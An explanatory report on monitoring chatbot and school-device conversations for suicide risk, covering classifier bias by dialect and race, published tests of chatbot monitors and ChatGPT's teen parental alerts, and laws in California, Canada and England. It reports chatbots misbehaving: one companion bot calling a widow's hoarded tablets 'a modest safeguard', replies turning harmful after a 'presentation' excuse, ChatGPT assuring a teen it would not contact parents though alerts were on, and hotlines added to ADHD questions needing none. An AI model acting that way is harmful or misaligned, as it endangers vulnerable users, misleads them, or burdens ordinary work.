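Vendors increasingly use large language models, which account for context better than keyword lists do. Some recent results on bias in these models are reassuring. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) tested whether models rate a patient's pain differently when only the patient's race or sex changes. Across 24 model configurations and 50 cases written by clinicians, ratings were equivalent to within one point, and the few small differences within individual models favoured Black patients. The test stated the patient's identity or implied it through a name, but it did not cover dialect, which was left for later work.

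That omission matters because a model can be biased against a dialect even if it treats the group fairly when the group is named. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) describes earlier research in which language models said fairly positive things about African Americans when the prompt mentioned race, but made negative judgements when only dialect implied the speaker's race. One likely cause is that African American English makes up only 0.007% to 0.18% of the documents in major training collections.

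*Not Safe for All* (2026) tested whether dialect affects image generators' safety filters beyond the effect of unusual spelling. It compared prompts rewritten in several dialects with copies containing a matching amount of random typos. Some dialects changed the filters' performance substantially, while typos made almost no difference. Indian English also made almost none, so the filters weren't reacting to everything nonstandard. Image prompts are very different from students' diaries, but the typo comparison is a good design that a school vendor could copy.

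Classifiers can fail completely in languages other than English. In *Assessing Suicide Risk in Arabic Crisis Helpline Calls* (2026), several models labelled all or nearly all cases as at risk. Their sensitivity was therefore perfect or near-perfect, but their labels provided no useful information. Other models worked better, and translating the calls into English could preserve performance.

There is much less evidence on people writing in a second language, and the closest comes from a different kind of school software. In *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers* (2023), Weixin Liang and colleagues found that programs meant to catch AI-written essays wrongly flagged, on average, more than half of the essays by non-native speakers but few of those by American eighth-graders. Those programs look for predictable wording, which there is no reason for a suicide classifier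 to do, so a similar error rate shouldn't be expected. There is even less research on how suicide classifiers handle disabled students' writing.

No school vendor appears to have published error rates by race, so nobody outside the companies has been able to test directly whether their products misread Black students more often. The claim that they do is an inference from similar systems, which is reasonable for threats and bullying but weaker for suicide.

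One cooperative district could provide better evidence. If precision differed between two groups as much as in the example above (31% against 18%), about 170 alerts from each group would usually be enough to detect the difference. Officials in Lawrence, Kansas, have already judged over 1,200 alerts, and districts record students' race. The people judging alerts for the study would have to do so without seeing students' names, because otherwise the study might measure their bias instead of the software's.

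### Students the software misses

A biased classifier can also fail a group by missing the people in it who are at risk. Coley, Johnson and colleagues (2021), in *Racial/Ethnic Disparities in the Performance of Prediction Models for Death by Suicide*, examined two models that used health records to predict suicide within 90 days of a mental health visit. Both worked well for white, Hispanic and Asian patients and poorly for Black patients, American Indian and Alaskan Native patients, and patients with no recorded race. When a standard statistical model flagged the tenth of visits it rated riskiest, it caught 62% of the visits by white patients that preceded a suicide, but only 10% of those by Black patients.

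The figure for Black patients is uncertain because only 65 of their visits, out of nearly 14 million in the study, preceded a suicide. The shortage of cases also partly explains the figure itself. Yates Coley told Kaiser Permanente Washington Health Research Institute (2021) that current methods maximise performance across the whole population, so they fit the largest group best. Coley said in Psychiatric News' *Suicide Prediction Models May Lead to Greater Racial Health Disparities* (2021) that health systems should audit every model by race and pause before using one that fails.

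Coley's models used diagnoses and prescriptions, but models that use text can have a similar problem. Sunny Rai and colleagues compared the Facebook posts of Black and white Americans in *Key language markers of depression on social media depend on race* (2024). Frequent use of "I", a well-known sign of depression, was associated with more severe depression among white people but not among Black people. Models trained only on Black people's posts still detected depression in Black people poorly, so collecting more data may not be enough. Monitoring software might therefore miss Black students in danger more often, even though it also flags Black students wrongly more often.

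The number of alerts per group can't show which of these is happening. LGBTQ students in American surveys report attempting suicide roughly three times as often as their classmates, so even a fair monitor should flag them more often. If the base rate were 1.5% for LGBTQ students and 0.5% for their classmates, a monitor with 90% sensitivity and a 1% false positive rate for both groups would flag LGBTQ students about 1.6 times as often. Of those flags, 58% would be correct, compared with 31% for their classmates. To show bias, a critic needs to know how many of the alerts were wrong.

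### What happens after the alert

The best figures on response come from CDT's polls of students at monitored schools. The 2022 rows below are from CDT's *Survey Research on Parent, Student, and Teacher Experiences* (2022).

| What students said had happened to them or another student because of monitoring | LGBTQ students | Other students |
|---|---|---|
| Trouble for something they did online (2023) | 50% | 39% |
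| Trouble for how they reacted when an adult confronted them (2023) | 39% | 31% |
| Monitoring outed someone as LGBTQ (2023) | 29% | 16% |
| Police or another adult contacted them over a suspected crime (2022) | 31% | 19% |
| An adult contacted them over their mental health (2022) | 46% | 30% |

LGBTQ students tend to have LGBTQ friends, so some of the gap may reflect whose troubles they hear about. The 2022 figures also come from only 78 LGBTQ students, so the true gap in police contact that year could have been from about 1 to 23 percentage points. CDT's 2023 slides break police contact down by grade, not by LGBTQ identity. The last row is a point in favour of monitoring, since LGBTQ students were also more likely to know of someone an adult had contacted about their mental health.

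Outing is the clearest example of a harm that falls on one group, because the same alert poses no comparable risk to a straight student. *Off Task* (Laird, Dwyer and Grant-Chapman, 2023) quotes a ninth-grader's parent who said the experience "kind of outed him" and called it very traumatic. In 2022, 70% of LGBTQ students thought a school that learned through monitoring that a student was LGBTQ should tell nobody. A quarter of parents thought the school should tell the student's parents.

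Students with disabilities seem to fare worse mainly once adults get involved. Among special education teachers, 44% knew of a student who got in trouble for how they reacted to being confronted, compared with 32% of other teachers, and 46% knew of police contact, compared with 30% of other teachers. However, special education teachers were less likely to know of a student who got in trouble for the online activity itself (48%, compared with 55%). The difference in reactions is believable, since some disabilities make it harder to stay calm when a principal demands an explanation. But special education teachers also report more training on the software, so they may notice more of its consequences.

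At Title I schools, which serve many low-income students, 46% of teachers said that police or another public safety agency received alerts outside school hours, compared with 24% at other schools. Bark conceded in a letter quoted by LA School Report that many officers have no training in helping a student in crisis and that a police visit can harm the student and the family. In 2025, about 6% of students at monitored schools told CDT that monitoring had led immigration enforcement to contact them or another student.

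CDT found no significant racial difference in students' reports of police contact in 2022, so the evidence of unequal responses by race is weaker than many critics of monitoring suggest. But the poll was too small to rule out a sizable difference. If about 50 of the 348 students were Black and 180 were white, a gap of less than 13 points would usually not have been statistically significant. CDT's own argument that Black and Hispanic students face more harm rests mainly on their greater reliance on school devices, which exposes them to more monitoring. The breakdowns by race and LGBTQ identity are also getting old, because the monitoring chapter of the newer *Hand in Hand* doesn't include them.

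Software may soon shape the response too. *Auditing demographic bias in AI-based emergency police dispatch* (Guey, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 language models on pairs of emergency scenarios to measure the effect of a person's religious appearance, gender or race. Religious appearance had the largest effect. Racial bias was stronger in English and gender bias in Mandarin, so testing a model in one language doesn't show that it is unbiased in another. Bias largely disappeared when the urgency was obvious and appeared systematically when it was unclear. Nearly all of a monitor's hardest cases are unclear, such as a student typing "I don't want to be here anymore".

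### Which inequalities carry over to chatbots

Unequal exposure carries over least from schools to AI conversations when the chatbot company runs the monitor, because the company can read what people type on a private phone as easily as on a school laptop. School vendors that scan chatbot conversations still monitor poorer students more, because those students rely more on school devices. A new inequality could also arise if people who can't afford a therapist bound by confidentiality confide in ChatGPT instead. Poorer people would then again be monitored more, but nobody seems to have measured this.

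The problem of misread language carries over most directly to chatbots, because their monitors use the same kinds of classifier on a much more varied population. Suppose a company monitors 100 million people a week, and a tenth of them write in a dialect that raises the false positive rate from 1% to 2%. The company would wrongly flag about 100,000 more of them every week. Long conversations give a good model more context to correct its mistakes, but they also give a bad model more chances to make them, because the dialect appears in every message.

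A chatbot company would find these errors harder to measure than a school district, because the company usually doesn't know its users' race. It could instead test the classifier on altered copies of the same text. *HALF* (2025) does this for suicide-risk detection by removing clues about the author from each post, then making versions with 18 combinations of gender, ethnicity and age. This test catches a model that reacts to the label "Black woman" but not one that reacts to how some Black women write, so it would also need versions in different dialects. Tests of the chatbots themselves have a similar gap. *SAFE-Teen* (2026), which simulates conversations with troubled teenagers, leaves young people with marginalised identities to future work.

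Human reviewers might correct some of the errors, as the people labelling tweets did once they knew which dialect a tweet was in. But to give reviewers similar help, the company would have to guess users' race from their writing, and many users would object to that more than to an occasional false flag.

Whether the unequal responses seen in schools carry over to AI conversations depends on who receives the alert. Only the user sees a hotline banner. A contact chosen in advance by an adult user is probably someone they trust. Police sent to a user's home can see the user's race, even if the reviewer who sent them didn't know it. Alerts to parents are the hardest case. In 2022, 47% of LGBTQ students told CDT that it was appropriate to tell parents about a possible mental health crisis, compared with 63% of other students. A chatbot that alerts parents may therefore discourage more LGBTQ teenagers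 than other teenagers from confiding in it, even though LGBTQ teenagers are more likely to attempt suicide.

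## How well monitors of chatbot conversations have performed

Most tests of monitors on real chatbot conversations come from the companies that run the chatbots, because few other people can see the conversations. These companies have products to sell. Independent testers usually have to make up conversations through role-play, so their data is often less realistic.

### What Ash's classifier missed

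*Beyond Simulations* reports the largest published test on real conversations, which were with Ash, a mental health chatbot made by Slingshot AI. Four of the paper's six authors work for Slingshot AI, and the company has helped fund a fifth.

Across the 20,000 conversations, clinicians confirmed 80 cases that the AI judge had flagged but Ash's separate classifier, which reads only what the user types, had missed. In 77 of these, the chatbot had given crisis resources anyway. The other three involved self-injury. In one, the user wrote the ambiguous abbreviation "SH" at the end of the session. In another, the chatbot got the user to commit to contacting a person but gave no hotline. In the third, the chatbot calmed the user down without mentioning a hotline, and the user later wrote that the urge had gone away. The researchers applied a strict standard and counted all three as failures.

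The paper's main failure rate is 0.38%, or three of the 800 conversations that the judge flagged. Many of the 800 were false alarms, which makes the rate look lower. Of the 80 real cases that the classifier missed, three (3.8%) received no crisis resources.

The headline figures also omit the classifier's own sensitivity, but the data allow a rough estimate. Clinicians read the random sample of 600 without knowing the software's classifications and found six cases, a base rate of 1%, which implies about 200 cases in the whole set. If the classifier missed 80 of these, it caught about 60%. But with so few cases in the sample, the true total could be over 400, which would raise the classifier's sensitivity to about 80%.

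Either way, the classifier would have been a mediocre monitor by itself. Ash did well mainly because the chatbot usually detected the danger too. A school vendor or parents' app can't rely on that, because it doesn't control how the chatbot replies.

### No failures in 600 conversations

Ash had given crisis resources in all six cases in the random sample, so the clinicians found no failures in 600 conversations. The true failure rate could still be above zero. If a share *q* of all conversations were failures, the chance of finding none in a random sample of *n* would be (1 − *q*)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for *q* gives approximately 3/*n*, which statisticians call the *rule of three*. For 600 conversations, this is 0.5%. At any higher failure rate, a sample of this size would contain at least one failure more than 95% of the time.

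Only about 1% of the conversations contained any danger, so if 0.5% of all conversations were failures, about half of the dangerous ones would have ended without crisis resources. The six cases alone are consistent with a similarly high failure rate, since a chatbot that failed 40% of the time would still handle six cases in a row correctly about 5% of the time.

The 77 successes out of 80 make such a high failure rate unlikely, unless the AI judge tends to miss the same conversations as Ash. That could happen if both are poor at recognising certain ways of talking about suicide. Only the study's random sample could reveal a shared weakness like this, and it is too small to rule one out.

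A larger sample would help, but the number of conversations needed grows quickly as the danger gets rarer. To show that Ash fails in fewer than one in ten dangerous conversations, clinicians would have to read 3,000 randomly chosen conversations without finding a failure. If only 0.15% of conversations were dangerous, they would have to read 20,000. Concentrating on conversations that the software nearly flagged takes less work. The Ash researchers reviewed some of these in September and found no failures among 318 conversations that the judge had flagged in only one or two of its four passes.

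### When the alert goes to a therapist

Grow Therapy, an American company that connects patients with therapists, offers its clients an AI coach to talk to between sessions. *Scalable Oversight for AI in Mental Health* (Scult, Havlik and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company monitored 352,649 of these conversations over ten months.

One language model writes the coach's replies while a second screens each message for signs of suicidal thinking, self-harm, psychosis, partner violence or a medical emergency. If the concern is mild, the system checks on the client and suggests resources. If it is serious, the system pauses the conversation, shows the 988 crisis line number and notifies the client's therapist, who then decides whether the client can use the coach again.

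Sending the alert to the client's therapist avoids several problems of school monitoring. The therapist is a licensed professional who already knows the client and can tell a new danger from something they discussed last week. The therapist also cannot suspend the client from school.

However, Scult and colleagues don't report how many alerts the system sent, how many were correct or how many dangerous conversations it missed, so readers can learn almost nothing about the monitor's accuracy from the huge number of conversations. They do describe one mistake, in which clinicians noticed that the system was sending people with panic symptoms to crisis resources they didn't need. The company adjusted the thresholds. Scult and colleagues say this reduced needless interruptions without weakening the detection of real dangers, but they give no figures for either.

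Their only comparison between the software and human reviewers covers the overall quality of conversations. Another language model scores every conversation, and clinicians confirmed problems in low-scoring conversations about four times as often as in the rest. Clinicians also read a random sample of conversations that the software didn't flag. The company could use this sample to estimate how many dangers the software misses, and publishing the result would be more useful than describing another 350,000 conversations.

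Scult and colleagues argue against making clinicians approve every reply, citing research in which even motivated people struggled to watch for rare events for more than half an hour. Gaggle's moderators, who worked through hundreds of items an hour, probably had the same difficulty. But all five people who wrote the paper have ties to Grow Therapy, which could not offer its coach at this scale if a clinician had to read everything. Three work for the company, a fourth advises it and the fifth is collaborating with it on research.

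### A monitor from outside

ASTRA, the external monitor from Rush University Medical Center in Chicago, has much better published figures but has been tested only on invented conversations. It is mainly a prompt in which three licensed clinicians instruct OpenAI's GPT-5 to read a whole transcript and mark which of eight problems it contains. Four of the problems concern the user, such as signs of self-harm, and four concern the chatbot, such as encouraging self-harm or flirting.

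In *Automated Safety Testing and Reporting Application for Conversational Safety Monitoring*, Szoke and colleagues (2026) tested a safety monitor on 100 conversations invented by three clinicians, each about 15 to 60 turns long. The clinicians were told to make half of the warning signs subtle, for example by having a user call life pointless. Two people labelled each transcript, and a third settled their disagreements, which affected 6% of the labels.

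ASTRA found all 21 conversations in which the user showed signs of self-harm and raised no false alarms for self-harm in the other 79. By the rule of three, its false positive rate could be as high as 3.8%. At a base rate of 0.15%, only about 4% of the alarms from a monitor with that false positive rate would be correct, even if it caught every real case. A test of 100 conversations can show that a monitor recognises danger, but it is far too small to show that the monitor would be usable where danger is rare.

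ASTRA was worse at judging the chatbot. It missed 6 of the 23 conversations in which the chatbot encouraged self-harm or responded badly to it, and 8 of the 25 in which the chatbot was rude, repetitive or otherwise inappropriate. Outside monitors are most needed to catch the chatbot's mistakes, because a chatbot company already has good reasons to look for users in danger but less reason to look for evidence against its own product.

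Szoke and colleagues declare no conflicts of interest and say their results don't show that ASTRA is ready for real use. The people labelling the transcripts worked from the same prompt as ASTRA, so the test mostly measured whether the software applies a set of definitions as people would. ASTRA also isn't fully independent of ChatGPT, because it runs on an OpenAI model and could share ChatGPT's blind spots. The team had to replace the default content filter on Microsoft's cloud service so that the model could process conversations about suicide.

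Human labels are an unreliable standard for some of these judgements. In *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues, 2026), 27 clinicians rated how concerning a chatbot's replies were in simulated conversations. The correlation was only 0.41 between two clinicians rating the same exchange and 0.49 between a clinician and an AI judge. The AI judge therefore matched a clinician's ratings about as well as another clinician did, but neither matched them closely. Clinicians find it much easier to decide whether a conversation mentions suicide or self-injury at all, and the Ash reviewers agreed on that 97% of the time.

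### ChatGPT's alerts to parents

Outsiders can test OpenAI's alerts to parents on the real product, because anyone can open a parent's account, link it to a teenager's and wait for an alert. This carries some legal risk, and Torney (2025), in *Questions for the Record for Robbie Torney, Common Sense Media*, told the US Senate that AI platforms' terms of service could discourage this kind of independent testing.

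Common Sense Media, an American nonprofit that rates technology for families, has tested the alerts more than once. In October 2025, it reported that they frequently arrived more than 24 hours late (Common Sense Media, 2025). In August 2026, OpenAI launched a version of ChatGPT with extra safeguards for users aged 13 to 17 and said that parents with linked accounts would now also receive alerts related to eating disorders (OpenAI, *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens*, 2026).

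On October 7, Common Sense Media's research arm, the Youth AI Safety Institute, published *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), a test of the new version. Testers opened more than a dozen new accounts, linked them to parents' accounts and wrote as one of four invented teenagers in crisis. One of these, a 14-year-old with an abusive father, asked for a plan to end her life. The conversations lasted from less than five minutes to an hour. All of them included explicit statements about suicide, self-harm or disordered eating, but no parent's account received an alert.

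The Institute also ran its standard set of mental health prompts on two older accounts, and both produced alerts.

| Teenager's account | What testers sent | Alerts | Time to arrive |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than a dozen new free accounts | Explicit crisis conversations of up to an hour | 0 | |
| Account aged 13, before the August launch | 990 prompts over several weeks, 541 of which called for crisis resources | 2 | Three hours and three days after the first crisis message |
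| Account aged 13, after the launch | 450 prompts, 251 of which called for crisis resources | 2 | Within an hour of testing on the topic |

OpenAI disputes the result. It told Fried (2026, *Not safe for kids*) that much of the testing took place before the accounts had finished linking, which can take several hours. It had told the Institute that accounts need to be linked for about three hours before alerts work. The Institute then checked and found that some but not all of its accounts had been linked for longer than that.

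It didn't publish how many accounts were in each group, which determines how strong the result is. If only five accounts had been linked for long enough, the lack of alerts would be fairly weak evidence, because a system that sent alerts 45% of the time would still miss all five 5% of the time, but if all of the accounts had been linked for long enough, the result would be strong evidence against the system.

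OpenAI's explanation also reveals a defect in what it told parents. The company mentioned the three-hour wait on its help page only after reviewing the Institute's draft. Parents are especially likely to link accounts on an evening when they are worried, and they would have had no reason to think the alerts weren't working yet.

The Institute instead attributes alerts to weeks of troubling conversations, not to how serious any one message is. If so, a teenager who had used ChatGPT only for homework could mention suicide for the first time without anyone finding out. This is plausible, but the test can't establish it. The accounts that produced alerts had longer histories, but they had also been linked for longer, and at least one was paid while all the new ones were free. However, the linking delay can't easily explain an alert that took three days. Testers could settle the question by linking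 two groups of accounts on the same day, giving only one group a troubled history, and sending the same message from all of them a week later.

The two alerts after the launch arrived much faster than those in the 2025 test, which is mildly encouraging. But neither gave the time of the conversation that had caused it, and no further alerts followed when testers kept writing about suicide and eating disorders. TechRepublic's *ChatGPT for Teens Adds New Safeguards* notes that parents also cannot read their child's chats through OpenAI's controls. A parent who gets an alert may therefore not know whether it concerns something from ten minutes ago or yesterday. The Institute says that some mental health apps for teenagers led to a phone call to a parent within 15 minutes of an explicit disclosure.

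In one test, ChatGPT told a 16-year-old's account that it wouldn't contact parents, although the account was linked and alerts were on. That statement may be technically true, because a separate system sends the alerts, but a teenager who confided in ChatGPT because of it would still feel betrayed when the alert arrived.

ABC News' *Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised* (2026) reports that Common Sense Media receives funding from OpenAI. That funding would be a reason to expect leniency, so it doesn't cast doubt on a harsh verdict. But the organisation also campaigns on children's use of technology, and its testers were looking for failures. None of its published tests measured how often parents receive alerts about teenagers who are fine, so the false positive rate is unknown.

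OpenAI could answer much of this with its own records. A critic quoted in Engadget's *Child safety experts are skeptical of OpenAI's ChatGPT for Teens* wants to know how many chats the company flags and reviews each day, how many people review them and how long they spend on each. Torney and Radesky, in *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens*, also ask how many families have linked their accounts. If few have, even alerts that worked perfectly would not help most teenagers.

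### What the companies publish

In October 2025, OpenAI said that work with more than 170 mental health experts had reduced ChatGPT's poor responses to people in distress by 65–80%. The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* reports that the share of responses about suicide that followed OpenAI's rules rose from 77% to 91%. In difficult test cases, independent clinicians found 52% fewer problematic answers than with an earlier model, according to KTNV's *OpenAI says ChatGPT can now better respond to conversations about self-harm*.

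OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* explains that the company built these tests from cases its models were already handling badly, so the error rates don't represent ordinary use. The remaining 9% therefore doesn't mean that ChatGPT fails one suicidal user in 11. More importantly, the figures measure the chatbot's replies, not how often the classifiers behind banners, bans and parental alerts are wrong. OpenAI has conceded that when ChatGPT fails to block content it should have blocked, it is usually because a classifier underestimated how serious the content was.

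The Youth AI Safety Institute got less favorable results for ChatGPT's replies. Child psychiatrists chose 201 prompts that called for a crisis resource, such as a hotline or a named type of professional. ChatGPT's replies included one 77% of the time before the teen version launched and 74% of the time afterward. For suicide and self-harm, the share of replies that named a hotline fell from 88% to 77%. The underlying model may have changed over the same weeks, so the teen version may not have caused these declines.

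OpenAI told Fried that its own, larger-scale data show an increase in hotline resources for users under 18. The Institute also sent ChatGPT 30 prompts about ADHD that needed no crisis resource, and 27 of the replies included one. Both sides could therefore be right, because a count of how often hotlines appear will rise even if the extra ones go to teenagers who don't need them.

Anthropic also runs a classifier for suicide and self-harm on its chatbot Claude. According to *Protecting well-being of users*, the classifier flags both possible suicidal thoughts and fictional scenarios about suicide, and a flag brings up a banner with helplines. Including fiction is sensible when the response is so mild, because a novelist can ignore the banner and a user who is only pretending to write a novel still sees it. The same classifier would be a poor basis for alerts to parents. In an outside test,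 Common Sense Media (2026) found that Claude offered crisis resources when testers signalled a crisis and stayed on the subject when they tried to change it.

Verily has published error rates, but only for simulated messages. In Nelson and colleagues' breakdown by type of crisis, the company's filter caught 94% of the messages about suicide. Two other safety filters caught 68% and 76%. The one that caught 76% also flagged almost half of the messages that weren't about suicide, some of which concerned other crises. Two products described as having a "suicide filter" could therefore perform very differently.

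### Context, fiction and slow decline

Language models can use context that keyword lists ignore. The clearest example comes from Ash. One user had told the chatbot about a private code in which shapes stood for things like suicidal thoughts and colours stood for the level of danger, with red meaning "about to do it". When the user later wrote only in code, the separate classifier didn't flag the messages because they didn't explicitly mention suicide or self-harm. The chatbot used the earlier explanation to interpret them and gave crisis resources.

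Context also helps monitors when someone changes the subject. One of the Youth AI Safety Institute's invented teenagers first asked about injuring herself, then repeated the question as a school project, and finally asked about sharpening knives for dinner. A monitor would need the earlier messages to detect that the last question may be about self-harm rather than cooking.

Fiction is still hard for monitors to distinguish from a confession, partly because people in danger use fiction as a cover. The Ash researchers tested how chatbots respond when someone who has asked about suicide or self-harm adds "This is for a presentation." The share of harmful replies rose from 0.4% to 10% for Ash's model, tested without its other safeguards, and from 13% to 58% for Kimi K2, a Chinese model. The test measured chatbots, not monitors, but monitors also have to assess whether such an excuse is true.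 None of the tests described here included a large set of dark stories by people who were not in danger, so it is unknown how often current monitors would report a horror writer.

In role-play, the chatbot helps write the fiction. *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (2026) used a language model to play users in crisis and recorded the replies of real companion chatbots. One of these users, an elderly widow, said she had put tablets aside in case she wanted to die. The chatbot, speaking as a character called Marcus, described this as "a modest safeguard" and stayed in character. In the scenario, the widow meant what she said, but a monitor that discounts everything said in role-play would have treated her words as part of a story. In another conversation, a content filter intervened, but the exchange then continued.

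Monitors also have difficulty with indirect statements. ASTRA caught all the subtle signs of self-harm in its test, but clinicians wrote them and may have used hints that clinicians recognise. Common Sense Media found in November 2025 that ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Meta AI had become better at handling explicit talk of suicide but still failed to recognise other mental health conditions common among young people. A teenager who stops sleeping or begins to hear voices may be in serious trouble without mentioning death.

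Slow deterioration is probably the hardest to detect, because no single message looks alarming. Weilnhammer and colleagues simulated 810 conversations between vulnerable users and nine chatbots, and the chatbots' behaviour became more concerning as conversations went on. It worsened fastest with users who had symptoms of mania or psychosis. These conversations had at most ten turns, but a real decline can take months. OpenAI's *ChatGPT recognize context in sensitive conversations* calls detecting risks that emerge over time a long-term challenge, and describes tests of "safety summaries" meant to help.

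Giving a chatbot a longer memory can cause harm too. Grow Therapy's clinicians found that as a conversation grew, its coach increasingly took the client's side in disputes with other people, so the company reduced how much of the earlier conversation the coach could access. A separate monitor could keep the full history without this side effect because it doesn't have to reply to anyone. It could also keep details that the chatbot deletes. One tester told ChatGPT about not sleeping and hearing voices, then said it was a joke and asked ChatGPT to forget it. ChatGPT removed the details from its memory, although it did recommend talking to an adult. But people sometimes really are joking, and a monitor that kept everything would treat their jokes as warning signs too.

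### From patients to everyone else

The most favourable results come from unusual groups of people who are easier to monitor. Ash's users were seeking help with their mental health, and those in the study had agreed to share their conversations for research. Grow Therapy's clients were already seeing a therapist. Such people probably describe their feelings more plainly than a student who quotes song lyrics or says that a maths test made them want to die. The false positive rate is therefore likely to be higher in a school, and the lower base rate would reduce precision further.

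The people in these studies also had less reason to hide. Someone who fears that a conversation might reach their parents or the police is unlikely to volunteer it for research, so the Ash data may leave out the most guarded users. If those users speak more indirectly, the software's sensitivity would be lower for them, and the study could not have detected this.

The consequences of an error differ even more. If Ash shows a banner to someone who doesn't need it, the person can keep talking. The AI judge in the Ash study wrongly flagged about 0.8% of harmless conversations, which is excellent for a tool that passes cases on to clinicians. In a district where 10,000 students each had one chat a week, the same rate would produce about 80 false alerts weekly, and a counsellor might have to call in each flagged student.

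Pausing the conversation is also safer for Grow Therapy's clients because they still have a therapist when the coach stops replying. If ChatGPT stopped replying to someone who confided in it because they had nobody else, that person would be left without support, and nobody would be responsible for deciding when the conversation could resume.

The Ash study's method would apply to schools better than its numbers would, since a school vendor could also have clinicians read a random sample of conversations. But if only 0.15% of students' conversations were dangerous, the sample would again need about 20,000 conversations. Nearly all would be the private conversations of students who had given nobody reason to worry, and the vendor would need a much better consent form than the ones families sign for a school laptop.

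## Rules and designs for chatbot monitoring, weighed for detection and privacy

Hanson counts nearly a dozen US states that require operators of companion chatbots to detect talk of suicide or self-harm and connect the user with a crisis service. Lawmakers passed these requirements without waiting for better figures on accuracy. Canada is still debating its rules, and England's standards for AI products in schools are not yet legally binding.

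### California's referral law

*California SB 243 (Companion Chatbots 2025)* took effect in January 2026. It covers chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over several conversations, with exceptions for customer service bots and some video game characters. This definition depends on what a chatbot can do, not on how the company markets it, so it probably includes ChatGPT as well as Character.AI.

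An operator must have a protocol for handling suicide and self-harm, publish it, and refer users who express suicidal thoughts to a hotline or text line. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. The law doesn't require the operator to tell a parent, a friend or the police.

From July 2027, operators must also report each year how many referrals they showed, without any personal information. That count will be weak evidence of how well detection works. A company with 100,000 referrals may have reached most of its suicidal users, or it may have shown hotlines to people who didn't need them, as ChatGPT did in 27 of 30 test replies about ADHD. To tell the difference, the state would need each monitor's precision and sensitivity.

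An earlier version of the bill would have produced better information, through audits and reports that the enacted law does not include. A California State Assembly analysis of the July 2025 text describes regular third-party audits, with a published summary of the findings, and reports on how often users expressed suicidal thoughts or the chatbot raised the subject.

The law requires "evidence-based methods for measuring suicidal ideation" but doesn't define them, so a company could cite research on a clinical questionnaire that its users never fill in. Connecticut chose the phrase "clinical best practices and expertise", which Hanson thinks may be just as ambiguous. Legislators could make these phrases more specific by requiring companies to publish the sensitivity and precision of their methods, measured on a random sample of real conversations.

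Hanson also describes a conflict with privacy law. Marking someone as suicidal is an inference about their health, and Washington and Connecticut heavily restrict the processing of such inferences. Oregon's chatbot law extends detection to self-harm "intent", which requires still more inference. One law may therefore require a company to make an inference whose use another law restricts. Consent doesn't fully solve this, because if people who use chatbots for mental health support withdraw their data, developers lose the examples they most need.

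### Canada's bill and the police

Canada's main proposal, the House of Commons' *Bill C-34* (2026), is not yet law. On December 5, a parliamentary committee had one day of public testimony left and planned to consider amendments in the new year, according to MediaPolicy.ca's *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (2026).

The bill goes further than California's law in one respect. When a user expresses suicidal thoughts or an intention to self-harm or seriously injure someone, the chatbot would have to interrupt the conversation immediately and direct the user to a crisis service where a human is available at that moment. But an interruption is riskier than a banner, especially for a user who has nobody else to talk to, and the bill doesn't specify how soon the chatbot may continue.

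The bill would require little beyond disclosure on police reporting. Each company would tell a new regulator what criteria it uses, "if any", to decide whether to notify the police about a risk of death or serious injury to others. It would also report how many notifications it made, which agencies it contacted and the circumstances, which would be left out of the public version. A company with no criteria could apparently comply by saying so. Still, a regulator that had read OpenAI's criteria in 2025 could have questioned the old imminence threshold before the Tumbler Ridge shooting.

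A duty to report could come later, because the bill lets the government add further measures for these emergencies by regulation. Geist (2026) notes in *Has the Government Read Its Own Bill?* that the bill leaves dozens of key issues to future regulations. British Columbia has separately asked for a Criminal Code change to make AI companies accountable (The Canadian Press, *B.C. attorney general seeks Criminal Code change after Tumbler Ridge AI chat*, 2026).

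The bill would also give accredited researchers access to some company data, but not to the content of chatbot conversations. This would protect users' privacy, but it would also prevent the researchers from checking a random sample of conversations for dangers that the monitor missed.

### England's standards for schools

England's education department wants monitors to look for a broader range of signs. Its standards for AI products that schools use with pupils, *Generative AI* (2026), list signs of distress that include mentions of suicide, references to depression or anxiety, spikes in night-time use, and phrases such as "no one will help". Under the standards, a product should respond in tiers, from pointing the pupil to support pages to alerting the school's safeguarding lead, the member of staff responsible for protecting children.

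Some of these signs could catch the slow decline that a search for explicit statements misses. They would also produce many false flags if products treated them all alike. In Lawrence, Kansas, an essay set off an alert just because it contained the words "mental health". The standards call for realistic testing and evidence for suppliers' claims, but they set no maximum error rate and don't require suppliers to publish their error rates.

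The rules on handling data are better than most American school practice. Suppliers should store only the minimum needed for monitoring and safeguarding, restrict access to authorised staff, and use the information for nothing else. The last rule would stop a school that bought software to prevent suicide from searching the same conversations for cheating. The standards also refer to a children's privacy code under which it should be clear to children if somebody is monitoring them. The experiment with recorded doctors suggests that telling people about monitoring reduces their trust less than not telling them.

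Suppliers don't yet have to prove that they meet the standards. The government plans to run a certification scheme and may make it compulsory if too few companies join, as Lucas reports in *Ed tech certification scheme* (2026). Schools, however, have been required by statutory guidance since September 1, 2026 to review the effectiveness of their filtering and monitoring at least once a year, according to SWGfL's *Keeping Children Safe in Education 2026*. Lawrence had no record of any such review of Gaggle. The English guidance assigns the review to the school's own leaders and requires them to record only whether filtering works on each device, so a school could keep all the required records without learning how many of its alerts were false.

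In Stanford's *Regulating AI Chatbots Used for Therapy and Emotional Support*, William Agnew of Carnegie Mellon University and three colleagues recommend that governments designate independent evaluators for chatbots used for mental health, and that developers give external auditors access to their models. The team had run tens of thousands of tests on commercial chatbots and analysed the chat logs of 19 people who reported psychological harm. With access to the models, auditors could repeat the chatbot tests without reading any customer's messages. They would learn how a chatbot replies to invented users, but not how often its monitor is wrong about real ones.

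### Six designs

These rules and proposals use only some of the possible designs. The table compares six, using evidence from schools and, for parents, from a monitoring app.

| Design | Who reads what | Who is told | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crisis help in the chat | A classifier reads the conversation | Only the user | About half of students in polls say monitoring makes them hold back | Some adults learned of a danger only from an alert |
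| A contact the user chose | A classifier, then company reviewers | One person the user named | 68% of students were comfortable with counsellors seeing their activity, 35% with vendor staff | Students have little say over who gets alerts, so schools offer no real test |
| Parents, without the transcript | A classifier, then company reviewers | Linked parents | 32% of parents worried by an app's alert had not known of the risk | 29% of LGBTQ students knew of someone whom monitoring had outed |
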